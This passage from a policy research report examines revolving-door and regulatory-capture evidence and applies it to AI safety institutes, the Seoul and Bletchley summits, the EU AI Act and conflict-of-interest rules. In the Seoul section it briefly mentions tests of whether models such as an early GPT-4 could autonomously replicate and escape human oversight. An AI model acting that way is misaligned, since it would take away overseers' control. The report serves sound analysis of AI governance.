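deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, found the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms, some of which often defended clients against the SEC.

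The SEC lawyers who went on to join these specialist firms were tougher in enforcement than other lawyers. If officials trade leniency for jobs, they should have been the most lenient, because these firms had the most to gain. Damages were 28% higher when the new employer's specialisation was at the 75th percentile rather than in the middle of the range. In these lawyers' cases, the SEC was also more likely to charge the company's chief executive and to refer the case for criminal prosecution.

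Lawyers who left for specialist firms may have got tougher outcomes partly because they were better at their work. If talent were the whole explanation, deHaan and colleagues would have expected tougher outcomes among lawyers who left for other kinds of firm too, but they found none. They also found some signs of favours, as lawyers who went to specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff.

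The findings on SEC lawyers and federal prosecutors may conflict less than they seem to. deHaan and colleagues could study only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, so they would have missed any cases dropped as a favour. In Miller and Curry's data, the main difference was in agreements not to prosecute. A lawyer hoping for a private job might be more willing to spare a company at the start, but fight hard in the cases that go ahead. The smaller fines that Miller and Curry found don't fit this explanation as well.

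Evidence from bank regulators is broader but less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for US bank regulators. More of them left for private employers when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency with jobs.

Lucca and colleagues think "regulatory schooling" explains these moves better than leniency in return for jobs. Under this theory, banks pay for people who know the rules, so regulators benefit from complicated rules that few others understand. This would harm the public in a different way from leniency. The researchers accept that broad patterns can't rule out favours in individual cases. Strict enforcement might also lead banks to hire more compliance staff, regardless of what the regulators they hire had done to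 earn the jobs.

The result most favourable to movement concerns agency heads. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) examines the heads of 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had moved between government and the private sector, and total penalties were nearly six times as large. These heads were also 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity.

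*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) suggests that such officials regulate actively to show their competence and to gain knowledge that companies will pay for. But most agency heads had worked in the private sector at some point, and many of those jobs may have had little to do with the industry they later regulated. A president who wants an active agency might also choose someone with business experience to run it. The 2024 paper gives the number of officials as roughly 500 in one place and 1,338 in another, so its precise percentages may not be reliable.

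### People who arrive from industry

Most of this research covers officials who leave government, but much of the concern about AI institutes is about people who join them. deHaan and colleagues looked at this second group in a smaller set of SEC records and found no consistent difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and other lawyers. They also cite two older studies, which found that members of the US communications regulator with industry experience were more supportive of the industry. Those results are hard to interpret because political party might explain the members' votes as well as their careers do.

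Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) note in *Conflicted Regulators* that temporary recusal from decisions about a former employer is common but little researched. They studied a looser connection, in which SEC accountants review company financial statements that their former employer audited.

*When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises research showing that an SEC accountant who used to work for Deloitte, for example, is less likely to spot an error if Deloitte audited the company. This is true even when the accountant has no financial stake in either firm and no continuing relationship with them. The effect fades as accountants gain several years' experience at the regulator.

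This comes closest to directly testing for shared assumptions, because it leaves out most of the selfish reasons for leniency. The cause could still be loyalty to old colleagues or a technical blind spot. For example, someone who learned accounting at Deloitte may find a mistake reasonable because Deloitte's staff would have made the same one.

The same summary cites a more blatant case, which The New York Times reported in 2021. Tax lawyers from the largest accounting firms joined the US Treasury, drafted rules that benefited their clients, and then returned to their old firms with promotions.

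In *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, Blumberg quotes Toynbee as saying that recruits from industry have practical knowledge and "are well equipped to focus on high-risk areas". Toynbee doesn't conclude that regulators should stop hiring them. A regulator could benefit overall from hiring them, even if they are less reliable on work connected to their old firms.

### Contacts or knowledge?

In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the value of former officials' contacts from the value of their knowledge. They looked at lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and measured how their revenue changed when that senator left office. The lobbyists lost an important contact at that point, but still knew as much about Congress as before.

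Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when a senator they had worked for left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. A lobbyist who brought in $500,000 a year would lose $120,000 of it. The remaining $380,000 could reflect knowledge, other contacts or both, so the result shows that contacts have value, but not that they matter more than knowledge.

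The evidence on government contracts is less clear. *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (ProMarket, 2025) reports that firms were almost twice as likely to win contracts after they appointed former regulators to top jobs. It suggests that firms mostly want their expertise in dealing with government agencies, and says the result partly eases the concern about illegal deals. But this expertise is hard to separate from knowing the people who work at an agency.

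Many former officials at large companies work outside the sector they dealt with in government. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes an analysis of 6,430 directors and senior executives at companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest US public firms. It found that 495 of them (7.7%) had come from government, but only 128 of those had stayed in the sector they used to work on. The military supplied 83 and the SEC 13. The researchers, Asaf Eckstein and two students, conclude that rules should differ between agencies and jobs because the revolving door affects them differently.

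### Research on AI policy itself

There is much less research on capture in AI policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences AI policy in the US. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17) and advocacy (13), followed by influence over academic research (10) and the management of information (9). Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the status of people in the industry, which is one of Kwak's forms of cultural capture.

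Job moves are not one of these six channels, though a former employee in government could help a company use several of them. The numbers measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a policy. The experts may also have had the same few well-known cases in mind. Interviews are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they can't replace records of who proposed a change and who accepted it.

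*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. If they were, their comments would be expected to contain more evidence than other people's. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

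Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. But they counted the evidence people submitted, not what officials relied on. Companies can also reach officials in less public ways, and a former company employee who drafts an internal brief inside government wouldn't appear in these data.

### How well the findings apply to AI institutes

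Most AI institutes can't refuse a licence or impose a fine, so their testers have less to offer companies than a patent examiner or a prosecutor does. A tester who wanted to please a company could still try fewer attacks, rate a weakness as less serious or word the report more gently. This would be hard to detect, because a test that finds nothing looks much the same whether the model is safe or the tester stopped too early. Patent examiners also had unusual freedom, since busy supervisors approved most of their decisions without much checking. Institutes that test in teams should be less exposed to one person's bias, unless most of the team hopes to work for the same few companies.

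Credit-rating analysts may be a better comparison for AI testers, because they assess companies without legal power over them. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that analysts gave slightly higher ratings, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, to companies they later worked for. deHaan and colleagues cite similar work in which such analysts were tough until their last year in the job. If AI testers behave the same way, their final months at an institute would deserve the closest attention. But rating agencies are private firms that compete for business, and public bodies don't face the same pressure to be accurate.

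Che's argument probably applies well to testers. Any developer can recognise the skill of someone who breaks the safeguards on a new model, and developers need people who can find such weaknesses before release. The argument applies less well to people who write technical briefs for international talks. Governments rarely publish these briefs, so a developer can't easily tell whether an official did careful work. The developer is more likely to know whether the official was agreeable in meetings. The incentive to be strict may therefore be weakest in the work that most shapes national positions.

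The small number of frontier AI developers also makes favours harder to study. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated hundreds of firms. An official who hopes to work for any of five AI companies has no need to favour one of them and could instead avoid positions that all five dislike, such as compulsory testing. Comparing the official's treatment of each company would not reveal this.

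The pay gap is also much larger than it was for patent examiners, who earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years and could start at up to $160,000 in a law firm. A larger gap makes it more tempting to please a future employer, whether the employer values leniency or skill. However, many institute staff gave up far more than that to join the government, so money may influence them less than it influences most people.

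The research on SEC accountants is the best guide to what happens when an institute hires from a developer. By analogy, a former OpenAI engineer might miss a weakness in another company's model if that company had adopted OpenAI's methods. A rule that kept the engineer away from OpenAI's own models wouldn't prevent this. The effect at the SEC faded only over several years, so a 24-month appointment at the UK AISI could end before a similar effect wore off. But an engineer who knows how OpenAI builds its safeguards may be better than anyone else at breaking similar ones. Former auditors have less opportunity to use inside knowledge this way when they review accounts.

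Like lobbyists who depend on a single senator, the former officials whom developers now employ may have contacts that lose value when a government changes. Those contacts may even become a liability, as they did for Anthropic when its former Biden administration staff annoyed Trump officials. Contacts among career diplomats could last longer, because diplomats usually stay when ministers leave.

Some of the most relevant evidence on dual roles comes from a 2022 study, cited by Duchin and Wang, in which German firms faced fewer enforcement actions after they appointed serving regulators to their boards. Paul Christiano's apparent dual role at OpenAI's nonprofit and the American institute gives him less opportunity to help OpenAI in this way, because the institute can't take enforcement action and he is recused from its model evaluations.

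The European Commission can fine developers, so the research on prosecutors and SEC lawyers applies more directly to its AI Office than to the British or American institutes. Researchers studying the office should look at the cases it drops as well as the penalties it imposes. They should also check whether its rules become needlessly complicated, since specialists who helped write a complex code of practice would be valuable to the companies that have to follow it.

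## Can the influence of former company staff be seen in international AI agreements?

The texts that governments agreed at the AI summits in 2023 and 2024 clearly include developers' ideas, but there is much less evidence that people who had moved between companies and governments put them there. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, helped with the wording of the Seoul commitments, but the UK government had already published their central idea, and the companies were going to sign the text themselves.

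Four questions help to tell these routes apart:

- Was a former or future company employee in the drafting chain?
- Does the text carry an idea that developers set out first?
- Could the idea have arrived another way?
- Did the state's position match the company's interest?

Influence counts as documented here if evidence connects a person or company to a particular change in a text or position. It is plausible if they had the opportunity and the result is consistent with their influence but also with other explanations. Otherwise it is unsupported, though it may still have happened.

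| Case | Influence through people who changed sides | Influence of companies by other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Plausible for details of wording, unsupported for the main idea | Documented |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Plausible | Plausible for the agenda |
| France and the EU AI Act, 2023 | Plausible | Plausible |
| UK and US refusal to sign in Paris, 2025 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
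| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Unsupported | Unsupported |

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul summit produced two texts about risk thresholds, meaning levels of danger that a developer should not exceed. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to one on 21 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the other the next day. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign their text.

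The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains voluntary commitments by AI companies. Each company promises to set "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it chose them. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below their thresholds.

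Irving, who had joined the UK AISI the month before, was certainly involved in the drafting. He says in *Reflections on AISI* that he was asked for input to make sure the technical details were right. He hasn't said which words he changed, and outsiders can't tell without seeing the successive drafts.

The idea of thresholds is older than his appointment. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published a policy with "AI safety levels", loosely based on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at least half the time on a set of tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause development or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

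But Anthropic credited this approach to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, his nonprofit's testing project, which later became METR. It also mentioned government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which ARC Evals published a week after Anthropic's policy, says that Christiano supplied much of the intellectual content. He had left OpenAI two years earlier. Whether the approach counts as a developer's idea is debatable, since a former OpenAI researcher worked it out at a nonprofit and a developer was among the first to adopt it.

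The UK government took it up next. In October 2023, almost six months before Irving started work, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed practices for developers to consider, including setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to particular safeguards at each one, and preparing to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. The paper says that some companies were already using practices on the list and that academics and civil society groups were considering others. The companies' influence counts as documented because government officials took up a practice that at least one developer had already adopted, they said in print that they were drawing on companies' practice, and the same practice was the core of an international agreement seven months later.

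The government also influenced the companies. It called the practice "responsible capability scaling". Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies' announcement in Seoul. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) said that it followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under that framework, the company could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue to develop it only if the risk was "high" or lower (OpenAI, 2023).

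Three of the largest signatories therefore arrived in Seoul with policies that already met most of the commitments' requirements. They also did not need a sympathetic official to protect their interests, because they could refuse to sign. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices like the Preparedness Framework.

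The Seoul text that the companies signed is weaker than the UK's 2023 paper on two points. The paper suggested that developers tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release, once the safeguards are in place. The Seoul text says that companies should share some details with their home governments "as appropriate", but it doesn't commit them to reporting a breach. The paper also suggested thresholds precise enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed one. The Seoul text says that it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A former DeepMind researcher could have suggested these changes, but so could a lawyer at any of the 16 companies or a British official who needed all 16 to sign.

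The commitments suited the companies in some ways, since they chose their own thresholds, faced no penalties, and could revise their approach if they publicly explained why. A promise to stop developing a model could still be expensive to keep. Anthropic had a further reason to be pleased, because it had written in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Rivals that accept similar limits are less likely to overtake a company that already has them. The British government also had a reason to prefer a voluntary text, having told MPs the previous November that it saw no need for an AI bill.

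Irving's part in the wording is therefore well established, and he may have improved or softened some details. But the claim that he brought the threshold idea into the British position is unsupported, and the dates count against it.

### A phrase in the ministers' statement

The ministers' text contains a more specific trace of work done close to the developers. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), governments recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could escape human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation". ARC Evals had used the same phrase for a model's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for such abilities before release and found it was bad at them. By October 2023, OpenAI was also using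 the phrase in its submission to the first AI summit (OpenAI, 2023).

Christiano is more likely than Irving to have carried an idea from one place to another. He helped develop the threshold approach, advised Anthropic on its tests for autonomy, and commented on a draft of *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. By the time of the Seoul summit he was head of AI safety at the American institute, and the United States signed the ministers' statement.

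There is still no evidence that he worked on the statement. The phrase had been public for eight months, and dozens of people in several governments would have known it. The phrase came from a nonprofit that publicly warned that voluntary promises would not be enough, so its use in the statement is hardly a win for industry.

The ministers' list of dangers also differs from the companies' lists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all named cyberattacks as a major risk, but the statement doesn't mention them. It concentrates on chemical and biological weapons and on loss of human oversight. It also links the weapons to existing treaties and a UN Security Council resolution, which looks more like the work of diplomats than of engineers. The governments planned to identify their own thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and to have proposals ready before the next summit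 in France. That would have given former company staff at the institutes a much larger role than checking a text that companies had agreed to sign.

METR expected people to carry these practices into government. In a 2023 paper, METR wrote that once developers had tested their policies in the field, the staff who had implemented them would be "immensely valuable resources" for regulators, who could write better rules by hiring them. It added that outsiders would probably want stricter standards than the companies had set for themselves. Critics see such hiring as a route to regulatory capture, but for some of the people who designed these policies, it was part of the plan for getting to regulation.

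### The Bletchley summit

On 24 May 2023, before the UK had an AI Safety Institute, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", voluntary measures the companies were considering, and possible international cooperation. The company heads also agreed to work closely with the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. Two weeks later, Sunak announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety.

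In a 2026 New York Times interview republished by The Star, Sunak said of the company heads that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". His recollection makes it plausible that the three men added to his sense of urgency. He might still have acted without them, because governments and newspapers were already preoccupied with ChatGPT that spring, and the G7 had begun its own work on AI.

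Matt Clifford, who later became the government's unpaid AI adviser, prepared the summit with Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser. Their job was to persuade countries and companies to take a shared approach. The UK government noted that very few people from the private sector had ever held this kind of diplomatic role. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in people who want to start technology companies, and returned to it straight after the summit. When an MP asked why he wasn't joining the new institute, he replied that his shareholders were patient, "but not infinitely patient".

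That gave him a general interest in a healthy technology industry, but he had not worked for a frontier AI developer, so he isn't a typical case of the revolving door. He described the companies as being on the other side of the table. His evidence to MPs, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is one of the fullest public accounts of how the summit's agreements came about.

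Clifford said that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the talks began. The government chose one that covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The companies' Seoul commitments used the same definition seven months later, without the word "today's". A definition like this limits the conversation to a few large developers and leaves out the makers of simple programs, such as those that screen tenants.

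Researchers at AI developers had helped to make "frontier AI" a subject for policy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which came out the same week as Sunak's meeting, argued that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind led the work, and his co-authors included Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, and Christiano. Leung also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, which defined frontier models by their potential to endanger public safety. She became the UK institute's chief technology officer later that year.

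The summit's focus on testing the most capable models closely matches both papers, and Leung's move makes her influence plausible. But anyone in Whitehall could read the papers, and many of their authors worked at universities and nonprofits. *Frontier AI Regulation* also argued that companies' self-regulation would not be enough, and discussed giving regulators enforcement powers and requiring licences for frontier models, but the UK settled for promises. If Leung was pressing the paper's whole argument inside government, ministers did not accept all of it.

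Other recruits from industry may have had some effect on the discussions at Bletchley. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the same committee that the taskforce had spent the previous months hiring from universities and companies, and that its early research "animated" the roundtables. Each roundtable opened with a presentation of that research. Critics complained that the summit dwelt on catastrophe, which developers liked to talk about, and neglected harms that AI already caused. But at least one presentation addressed such a harm, demonstrating that a chatbot gave less ambitious advice to people whose questions suggested they were working class.

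The most concrete result for the companies was an agreement by nine developers, including Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. As in Seoul, the companies were parties to the agreement and so had a direct say in it. Clifford told MPs that it was not binding and that a company could in theory withdraw the next day. The UK also didn't ask for the models' weights, the closely guarded numbers that make up a trained model. Clifford argued that testers needed only the kind of access the public would get. This position was convenient for developers, but it is also technically reasonable, and nothing connects it to a former employee.

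The organisers tried to limit commercial influence on the summit's scientific report. Clifford said they had asked the 28 participating countries to nominate experts without "big commercial interests". They didn't apply the same standard to the background papers. The expert panel that commented on the discussion paper included William Isaac of Google DeepMind, along with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor who is often sceptical of companies' claims about AI. The paper names all its reviewers, so readers can consider who employs them.

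### France and the EU AI Act

In the French case, the move was instead from government to a company. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. The following year he became a founding adviser to, and shareholder in, the French AI developer Mistral. In November 2023, when the EU was close to finishing its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. Their joint paper proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

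This was very close to what Mistral wanted. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, publicly argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. O had backed an open letter that summer in which more than 150 European executives warned that the draft law would damage Europe's competitiveness. Both men also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, set up in September 2023. O was therefore officially advising the government while he held a stake in a company that the law would regulate.

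The year before, France's transparency authority, the HATVP, had allowed O to work as a consultant after leaving office, on condition that for three years he did not lobby former colleagues who were still in government or officials who had reported to him. O denied that he had a conflict of interest and said that he had respected the conditions. They left him free to write open letters and to advise the government when it asked, so he could have influenced France's position without breaking them.

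France might well have taken the same position if O had never joined Mistral. President Macron wanted Europe to have AI companies that could compete with American ones, and Mistral was France's best hope of producing one. Mensch could speak to ministers himself. Germany had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, and Italy reached the same view with no former minister of its own at Mistral.

France did not get everything it asked for either. The final law sets binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful, though it relaxes some duties for open-source models, which were Mistral's speciality. Macron criticised the deal in December 2023, and France accepted it in February 2024. A few weeks later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed politicians who had heard Mistral described as Europe's alternative to American technology.

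The state's position matches the company's interest more closely here than in the other cases, and one person had strong ties to both the state and the company. But the case includes no message, meeting record or participant's account that connects O to the joint paper, so his influence on it is only plausible.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 is evidence against the idea that technical staff decide what governments sign. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The UK and the US refused, although their AI institutes, the two best known, both employed former OpenAI staff in senior technical posts.

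The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. Reuters reported beforehand that the delegation he led would not include technical staff from the American institute, which would mean that Christiano and his colleagues did not attend.

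The American position suited companies that wanted less regulation, but developers didn't all want the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it had paid too little attention to the risks of advanced AI. His complaint resembles part of the British explanation, but the resemblance doesn't show influence. Anthropic was not alone in its concern about national security, and there is no sign that a former developer employee persuaded British ministers not to sign.

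It's unclear whether British ministers overrode their experts. The UK AISI hasn't published its advice on the declaration, and its staff may have disliked the text or had no strong view of it. The American case is clearer, since a new administration changed the country's approach within weeks, with little apparent regard for the US institute's technical work. Trump also went against the advice of Tarun Chhabra, the former negotiator now at Anthropic, when he allowed chip sales to China in December 2025.

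These decisions were about whether to sign a text or permit a sale, which political leaders can judge for themselves. They are poor evidence about influence over definitions and test methods, where leaders depend much more on specialists. A minister who can reject a whole declaration on principle may still accept an adviser's threshold for "frontier" models without checking it.

### The US–China dialogue

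The 2026 talks between the US and China are the hardest case to assess, because the technical advisers on both sides are unknown. Public accounts name senior political figures such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but not any specialists from the American institute or the security agencies who may have taken part, or any staff whom developers may have lent to the delegation. Christiano's participation would be of public interest because of his roles at the institute and on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but there is no evidence that he has taken part in the talks.

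Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, co-led the American delegation at the 2024 meeting in Geneva. But the meeting produced no joint text that he could have shaped in a company's favour, and his later job is not evidence of what he argued there.

The main reported result of this year's talks is that, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. This partly matches the position of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. But the administration had punished Anthropic over that dispute, so the company is an unlikely source of the agreement. A more obvious source is the understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

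Influence would be easier to trace if the two governments agreed on a written definition of frontier models, or of the "incidents" they are supposed to report to each other. Researchers could then compare the wording with developers' policies, as they can for Seoul. To say anything about the people involved, researchers would also need a list of who advised each delegation and who employed them.

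## How are conflicts of interest handled when someone joins from a developer or holds both posts?

Governments usually attach conditions when they appoint people with company ties. Officials ask which interests a recruit has, then decide whether the recruit should stand aside from some decisions, sell shares or give up another job. These conditions deal with money better than with loyalty or inside knowledge. Someone also has to judge whether the conditions are enough. In September 2026, a British department's judgement on this lasted only days after it became public.

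### Four measures, from weakest to strongest

| Measure | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government knows about the interest | The interest itself, and anything the person left out |
| Recusal | The person takes no part in certain decisions | Shares, friendships and influence over colleagues |
| Divestment | The person no longer gains when the company does well | Loyalty, friendships, hopes of returning and unvested shares |
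| Refusal | The person doesn't get the post, or has to give up the other one | Informal advice, with fewer safeguards |

The other three measures depend on an honest and complete declaration, because officials can't manage a tie they don't know about. Recusal places little burden on the person who steps aside, but colleagues still know which result that person would prefer. For example, if the head of an institute steps aside from a decision about a former employer, the deputy who takes over still works for the head.

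People from young AI companies can find it difficult to sell their shares, which may have no ready buyer. Unvested shares cannot be sold at all, so a recruit who keeps them while on leave has to rely on recusal.

Refusing to appoint a conflicted person is the only measure that keeps them out of the post altogether. The Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns as head of the American institute, though reportedly for political reasons. But a government can still ask someone for advice after refusing them a post. The Cabinet Office Propriety and Ethics Team's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) notes that many outsiders advise the British government informally, without a defined role, so an expert who is too conflicted to appoint could face fewer checks than an appointee.

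### The American rules

The main American rule is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own financial interests. GovInfo's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* expressly includes special government employees, the part-time advisers who may keep a company salary.

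The law also covers the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners, any organisation the official serves, and any company with which the official is negotiating for a job. Paul Christiano, for example, sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and appears to still advise the American institute, so he would have to stay out of matters affecting the nonprofit's finances even if he owned no OpenAI shares.

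Officials can avoid breaking the law by selling the interest or recusing themselves. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) also exempts some interests that are too remote or too small to matter, and explains that the person who appointed an official can grant an individual waiver. For a waiver, the official must first disclose the interest in full, and it must be "not so substantial" that it seems likely to affect the integrity of their work. Special government employees on formal advisory committees can instead get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

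In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a partner in a venture capital firm. Sacks had sold or was selling most of the relevant holdings, and the White House judged that the rest were not substantial enough to affect his work. One factor in such decisions is the size of the interest relative to the official's total wealth. A $500,000 stake is 0.1% of a $500 million fortune but half of an engineer's $1 million in savings, so a rich investor may get a waiver more easily than an engineer with the same stake.

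The one-year rule on former employers is separate from section 208. It normally keeps an official out of matters in which the old company is a party, if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. The agency can allow the official to take part anyway if the government's need is great enough.

This rule covers only matters that involve specific parties, which leaves an important gap for AI policy. If an engineer leaves OpenAI, sells all her shares and joins the American institute, she should normally take no part in tests of OpenAI's models for a year. But she could help write a general definition of "frontier" models on her first day, even if that definition determined which of OpenAI's models a future agreement covered. If she still owned shares, section 208 might stop her, since it can also apply to decisions about a small, identifiable group of companies.

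### The British rules

British civil servants face no equivalent one-year rule. *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024), the government's guidance for departments, requires successful candidates to declare relevant interests before they receive a job offer. These include shares, outside jobs, previous employers and the interests of close family and friends. The guidance covers secondees and fixed-term staff, so it applies to the UK AISI's specialists on 24-month appointments.

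A line manager usually decides what to do about a declared interest. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, is ultimately accountable for the decision. The department has to remove an actual conflict, for example through recusal, divestment or ending one of the roles. A potential or perceived conflict can continue if the department manages it. Managers should consider how they would defend their decision to a judge or the public.

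This approach is more flexible than the American one and covers friendships, which section 208 does not. But it relies heavily on the judgement of managers who may badly want to hire the person. Departments must publish the interests of their board members and the paid outside jobs of senior civil servants, but not the conditions they set for an engineer who arrives with shares in an AI developer. Outsiders therefore can't check how the UK AISI handles conflicts among most of its technical staff.

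### The EU rules

The EU AI Office's staff work under the general rules for EU employees. Candidates must disclose possible conflicts of interest before the Commission hires them, and the Commission considers whether these would impair their independence. Staff must not deal with matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. They also may not keep a stake in a company under the Commission's authority if the stake's size or nature could compromise them.

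The AI Act sets a stricter test for its scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must manage any conflicts.

A researcher who works for Google DeepMind therefore can't join the panel by promising to stay out of discussions about Google. The harder cases are people who recently left a developer or whose university laboratory receives money from one. The Act sets no waiting period for former employees, so the Commission has to judge whether they are now independent.

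### Ian Hogarth's agreement

The fullest public example of entry conditions at an AI institute is the agreement with Ian Hogarth, the investor who has chaired the UK AISI and its predecessor since June 2023. He agreed the terms with the permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when he was appointed, according to the department's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

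The department identified four of Hogarth's investments as directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, and arranged to receive no personal financial gain from the shares he kept. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had not judged it to be within scope.

The agreement also fixed the sale price of the assets at their value when Hogarth became chair, so he couldn't profit from anything he did or learned as chair while he looked for a buyer. If a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000 and the buyer would gain £200,000. The department's account doesn't include the buyers' names or the size of the stakes.

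Hogarth could continue as a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but had to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also gave up any direct economic interest in such companies, except as a passive minority investor in a fund. He had to recuse himself from the institute's procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and he could not share non-public information from the institute with his outside interests.

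These terms are strict about money, and they cost Hogarth any share in Anthropic's enormous growth since 2023. They do less about personal ties. Hogarth invested in Anthropic early and may have known its founders well, but the main terms the department published don't require him to stand aside from decisions about testing its models. Because he still works at Plural, he also has to keep what he learns at the institute out of his investment decisions, and outsiders can't easily check whether he does.

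### Matt Clifford's earlier adviser post

Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit, became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. His job included advising on policies to grow the UK's AI sector. He already chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk scientific research with public money.

*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, shows that Clifford's terms were looser than Hogarth's. He had to sell his shares in Faculty, which he had done by late February 2025, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. He could keep his other AI investments but could not buy more, or change the size of his holdings without permission. He also had to stay out of investment decisions about these companies and all public procurement decisions.

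Freezing an investor's holdings stops them from trading on inside information, but they still gain if the sector does well. That interest mostly matched the aim of Clifford's job, which was to help British AI companies grow. It could have been a problem if he had needed to recommend a policy that would hold them back.

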